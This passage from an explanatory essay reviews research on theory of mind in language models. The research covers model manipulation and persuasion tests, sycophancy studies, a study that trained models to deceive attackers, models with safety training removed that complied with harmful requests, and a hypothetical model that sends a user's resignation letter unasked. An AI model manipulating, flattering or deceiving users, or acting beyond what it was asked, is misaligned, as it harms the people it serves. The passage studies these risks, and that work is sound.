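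But the extra tactics often made no significant difference to what participants believed or did. In the policy experiments, the two versions of the model didn't differ significantly in effectiveness, although both were more effective than the cards on three of the four outcomes. The model tended to be less successful when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more successful when it maligned other groups. These are only correlations, and the model may, for example, have tried to frighten people who were already resisting its arguments. The researchers also didn't correct the correlations for the number of tests.

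The results also varied by topic. Gemini was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the cards were unusually persuasive. A company that tested its model on only one topic could therefore underestimate the risk in another.

Google included results from this method in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI also discuss manipulation or related behaviour in published documents about their models. The EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities when these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. According to Akbulut and colleagues, both the Act and the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

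Neither DeepMind's method nor the EU's definition depends on whether a model has theory of mind. This is reasonable, because o3 persuaded people even though it had failed the test of planning theory of mind, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was much better at answering questions about beliefs than at changing them. A theory of mind score would therefore be a poor substitute for measuring a model's effect on people.

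Outcomes are also hard to measure because researchers can't ethically cause participants serious harm. DeepMind's experiments used bonuses of a few dollars and fictitious supplements, and their results included honest persuasion as well as manipulation. A regulator still has to judge whether a model that can influence a decision worth a few dollars could also persuade someone to give up their savings.

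## Theory of mind and alignment

An aligned system has to work out what people want and then help them get it. Theory of mind is useful for the first step, but the second depends on the system's aims, which theory of mind doesn't supply. A chatbot that swindles a customer can use the same knowledge of what she wants as one that helps her.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

People rarely state their goals in full. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) gives the example of a user who types "Help me file my tax return". She may want to complete the return herself, find an adviser or just learn how filing works.

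People may resolve such questions by inverse planning, an account that Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) set out in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. On this account, people reverse the process of planning, which leads from beliefs and desires to an action, and infer from an action the beliefs and desires that would have led to it. *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* (Jara-Ettinger, 2019) explains the idea in terms borrowed from AI. People assume that others seek rewards and avoid costs, and they infer from what someone does which rewards she is probably after.

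Suppose that 30 percent of people who type the request want to do the return themselves and 70 percent want an adviser. The user's next message asks which box her freelance income goes in. She could have asked for the names of some advisers instead. Let U be how useful a message is for a given goal. The question about the box has a U of 2 for someone doing her own return and 0 for someone who wants an adviser, and asking for names has the opposite values. (All these figures are invented.) A common assumption is that people usually choose the more useful action, but not always:

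P(action | goal) = e^U(action, goal) / Σ e^U(any action, goal)

Someone doing her own return would then ask about the box with a probability of e² / (e² + e⁰), or 0.88. Someone who wants an adviser would ask about it with a probability of 0.12. Bayes' rule gives the probability that this user wants to do her own return:

P(own return | asks about box) = (0.88 × 0.30) / (0.88 × 0.30 + 0.12 × 0.70) = 0.76

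One question has raised the probability from 30 to 76 percent, so the chatbot should explain the form.

Theory of mind matters most here because the calculation assumes that the user's beliefs are correct. In Jara-Ettinger's example, you are waiting in a café for a friend who doesn't come, probably because she is waiting for you at the café's other branch, near her office. If you considered only her desires, you might conclude that she didn't want to see you. A system that can't represent false beliefs will often misread desires.

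Writing down everything a system should value is error-prone, so engineers working on alignment have used programs that infer a person's rewards from her actions and adopt them as their own. Jara-Ettinger points out that a simple list of rewards can't easily express many ordinary desires, such as wanting coffee only after eating. Inferring rewards is also a separate step from adopting them, so a fraudster's program could infer what a person wants and use that to choose how to tempt her.

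### How theory of mind could make models more helpful

Street describes several other ways in which theory of mind could help. A model could leave out what a user already knows, suggest a more conciliatory comment to one of two quarrelling co-writers, or refuse a request when the user seems to intend to hurt someone. It could also notice false beliefs. If a patient asks how to treat a side effect that her medicine doesn't have, answering the question as asked would leave her misinformed.

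Mistaken inferences become more serious when a model can act on them. In another of Street's examples, a user complains about her boss, and the model infers that she wants to resign and sends a resignation letter.

A model that scores better on theory of mind tests isn't necessarily more helpful. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied four methods that had raised the scores of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B on such tests. Two were prompts, such as an instruction to take the other person's perspective, and two were kinds of further training. None significantly improved the models' help with mathematics, physics, programming or editing.

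The results were better for counselling conversations. The perspective-taking prompt raised GPT-4o's empathy score on one benchmark from 6.52 to 6.91. Reinforcement learning on theory of mind problems raised Llama's empathy score from 7.04 to 7.14 but lowered its ethics score from 5.85 to 5.50. The 100 people who talked to the different versions and ranked their replies showed no consistent preference.

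This supports the argument by Wang and colleagues that understanding a social situation in a story doesn't guarantee that a model can take part in one. It is weaker evidence about whether theory of mind helps. What the user wants is explicit in a mathematics problem, so the model has little to infer. The methods may also have taught the models to answer test questions without improving their understanding of people.

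### Sycophancy

A model can also use what it infers about a user to flatter her, which developers call sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment that calls for correction or doubt. Under this definition, confirming a user's correct answer isn't sycophancy.

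Some sycophancy may come from misunderstanding users. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models what they assumed about people asking for personal advice. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the answers. The researchers then found patterns in the models' internal activity that corresponded to such assumptions. Strengthening the pattern for "this user wants emotional support" made replies more validating, and strengthening the one for "this user wants information" made them less validating.

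Cheng and colleagues think that models apply the norms of human conversation to users who expect something else from a machine. They showed people messages that implicitly asked for reassurance. When the listener was a person, 94 percent thought the message called for reassurance or comfort, compared with 58 percent when the listener was an AI system. If they are right, models that understood users more accurately would flatter them less. But the two groups answered different questions, since one judged what somebody else was seeking and the other imagined sending the message and said what they would expect. And because 58 percent is a majority, a model that assumed these users wanted reassurance would be right more often than not.

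Other evidence suggests that accurate inferences about a user's views can make sycophancy worse. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 students and gave them to two models as context for explaining political topics. The explanations reflected a student's views more closely only when the model had inferred those views correctly, and the increase was between a quarter and half a point on a four-point scale.

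But more information about a user doesn't always have this effect. In the same study, a stored profile of the user made Gemini 2.5 Pro's personal advice 45 percent more agreeable but had no significant effect on GPT-5.1's. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. An earlier conversation with a different person also raised it, so the models weren't only adapting to what they knew about this user.

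An experiment by Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, shows that the same assumption can lead to different behaviour. They trained copies of one model on invented articles about why people use chatbots. One copy's articles described users as mostly wanting to exploit others. That copy was more likely than the others to assume that users were seeking validation, yet it flattered them least. This did not make it a better assistant, because it also attributed bad intentions to 78 percent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 percent for the other copies.

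A model's responses also depend on the goal it is given. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) reports that when researchers told models to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback, every family of models tested put more weight on appearing kind and less on actually being kind or informative.

Training could unintentionally give models a similar aim. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that users clearly prefer AI that validates them unconditionally, and developers train models partly on users' preferences. But this pressure may be weaker than that finding suggests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human ratings used for such training. In the collection with the largest gap, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5 percent of comparisons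 and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent. In the collection with the smallest gap, the figures were 15.8 and 14.3 percent. The preference for agreeable replies was often strongest when the user was right.

### Deception

Deception depends on theory of mind more directly than flattery does. *Understanding Large Language Models* explains that deceiving someone on purpose requires a plan that includes the victim's false belief.

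*Playing Along* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measured both abilities in the same models. In one of its scenarios, an attacker knows that Diana works in a company's Operations division and wants to find out her department and team. The defender, a language model, has to make the attacker believe a false answer. The defender doesn't know what the attacker already knows, and if it names a department outside Operations, the attacker will notice the lie. The researchers trained the defender with rewards for deceiving the attacker, correctly estimating what the attacker knew, or both. The table gives percentages for the defender based on Qwen3-14B.

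| Reward in training | Deceived attackers with prior knowledge | Correctly estimated the attacker's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 36 |
| Deceiving the attacker | 34 | 49 |
| Estimating its knowledge | 41 | 53 |
| Both | 42 | 59 |

Training the model only to estimate what the attacker knew tripled its success at deception, and training it only to deceive made its estimates more accurate. The two abilities had an average correlation of 0.92 across six kinds of defender and four kinds of attacker.

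This is good evidence that theory of mind helps a model deceive a suspicious target, though the targets were other models, not people. It doesn't show that theory of mind makes a model more inclined to deceive. Every trained defender had instructions to mislead the attacker, so the training made it better at following that instruction. The deception also had a good purpose, which was to protect Diana's privacy.

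Some behavior that looks deceptive does not involve theory of mind. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) found that models' behavior sometimes looked deceptive when the proposed mechanism was absent. But in other experiments, changing what the recipient knew affected whether a model preferred a false answer, as one would expect if the model was taking the recipient's beliefs into account.

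### Understanding without concern

People can know what someone feels (cognitive empathy) without sharing the feeling (affective empathy), as Jones and colleagues' study of boys with psychopathic tendencies suggested. Street cites research in which the ringleaders of school bullying had better theory of mind than their followers, their victims and the children who defended the victims. She also cites studies in which children became more cooperative as their theory of mind developed. These findings are compatible if theory of mind helps children do whatever they are already inclined to do.

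Language models also seem able to understand people without behaving safely. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) undid the effects of safety training in three small models. The models then complied with harmful requests, but their scores on theory of mind tests didn't change significantly. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result. So a high score on these tests is no evidence that a model will refuse harmful requests.

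The comparison with psychopathy is misleading if it suggests that a model without affective empathy will exploit people. A swindler wants something for himself, such as money, and lacks the concern for his victim that might have stopped him. A model's behaviour depends on its training and instructions, and it has no obvious need for money. It could also treat people well without sharing their feelings, as a tax adviser can serve a client honestly without sharing her anxiety about the bill.

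The comparison also fails because people often understand others by imagining themselves in the same position. Aoshima and Akiyama argue that this relies on the two minds being alike, and nobody can assume that a person and a language model are. A model therefore has to learn about loneliness from what people have written, and people can't judge a model's motives by their own. A friend's sympathetic message usually indicates that the friend cares, but a model can produce the same message because its training rewarded sympathetic wording.

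However, understanding and aims are not completely separate. Kumar and colleagues also had groups of five agents share a limited resource for a simulated year. All 15 groups exhausted the resource when one agent was a copy trained to believe that users exploit others, while 14 of 15 made it last when that agent was a copy trained to believe that users help others. The training articles described users' motives, not how the model should behave, but they may also have changed the model's own aims, since the distrustful copy scored higher on questionnaires about manipulative and callous traits.

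### Does theory of mind matter more for manipulation?

Theory of mind is useful for both good and bad aims, but it might still matter more for manipulation than for alignment. The argument has three premises: theory of mind makes models better at manipulating people, a poor understanding of people no longer holds alignment back, and the two effects can be compared on one scale.

The evidence for the first premise is mixed. In the persuasion experiments, OpenAI's o3 often persuaded people while asking them almost nothing, and personal data made political messages only slightly more persuasive. But the defenders in Xiao and colleagues' study did much better when they knew what the attacker knew. The premise seems true when the target checks what she hears against her own knowledge, but doubtful for mass persuasion.

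The second premise is plausible for everyday requests. Gong and colleagues suggest that models may already understand users well enough for most tasks, which would explain why people hardly noticed any improvement. The models that lost their safety training also support the premise, since they understood people as well as before but behaved worse.

But models still misread people. Cheng and colleagues showed annotators three of a model's guesses about a user, which the model had ranked first, fifth and tenth in likelihood. By chance, annotators would pick the top guess a third of the time. They picked it more than 40 percent of the time for every model, but the difference from chance was significant for only two models. The test was hard because all the guesses were plausible.

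Some problems would also remain even if a model understood someone perfectly. Street describes a voter who wants to choose the best candidate for her community but prefers answers that don't challenge her political biases. A model with theory of mind can recognize both desires, but somebody still has to decide which one it should serve.

The third premise is the weakest. Researchers measure persuasion in opinion points or games won, and helpfulness in correct answers or ratings, and no exchange rate connects them. Even with a common unit, the result would depend on how people use the model. Suppose that better theory of mind adds a benefit B to each honest conversation and a harm H to each manipulative one, and that a share m of conversations are manipulative. The average effect is then:

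(1 − m) × B − m × H

The net effect is zero when m = B / (B + H). If the harm is 20 times the benefit, better theory of mind does more harm than good once more than about 5 percent of conversations are manipulative. If harm and benefit are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. Nobody has good estimates of B and H. To get them, researchers would have to improve one model's theory of mind and measure how much better it became at both helping and manipulating the same people. Gong and colleagues measured only help, and Xiao and colleagues measured only deception.

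Manipulators probably gain more from theory of mind than honest helpers do, because helpers can ask people what they want. If a chatbot doesn't know whether a user wants an adviser or help with the form, it can ask her, and she will correct a wrong guess. A fraudster can't ask a victim which lie she would believe, so the ability to infer what people haven't said is more useful to him. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) lists invasion of privacy among the risks of this ability. Theory of mind also helps in competition. In simulated negotiations that Street cites, agents that could follow more layers of beliefs about beliefs beat those that followed fewer, up to the fifth layer.

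On the other hand, a manipulator can try a fake deadline on everyone and ignore the people who don't fall for it, but an honest helper can't give every user the tax help she wants with one standard reply. Nor can the helper always find out what a user needs by asking. The patient who is wrong about her medicine can't report the mistake, because she doesn't know she is making it. A model also needs theory of mind to recognise a manipulator, or to mislead one as Xiao and colleagues' defenders did.

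So the general claim is unproven, and the answer probably differs from task to task. Theory of mind should matter little for solving a well-specified programming problem or mass-producing a scam, but it should matter a great deal, and equally, for counselling a distressed user and for defrauding her. In those last two cases, whether better theory of mind is good or bad for the user depends on the model's aims, which a developer can't infer from a theory of mind score.
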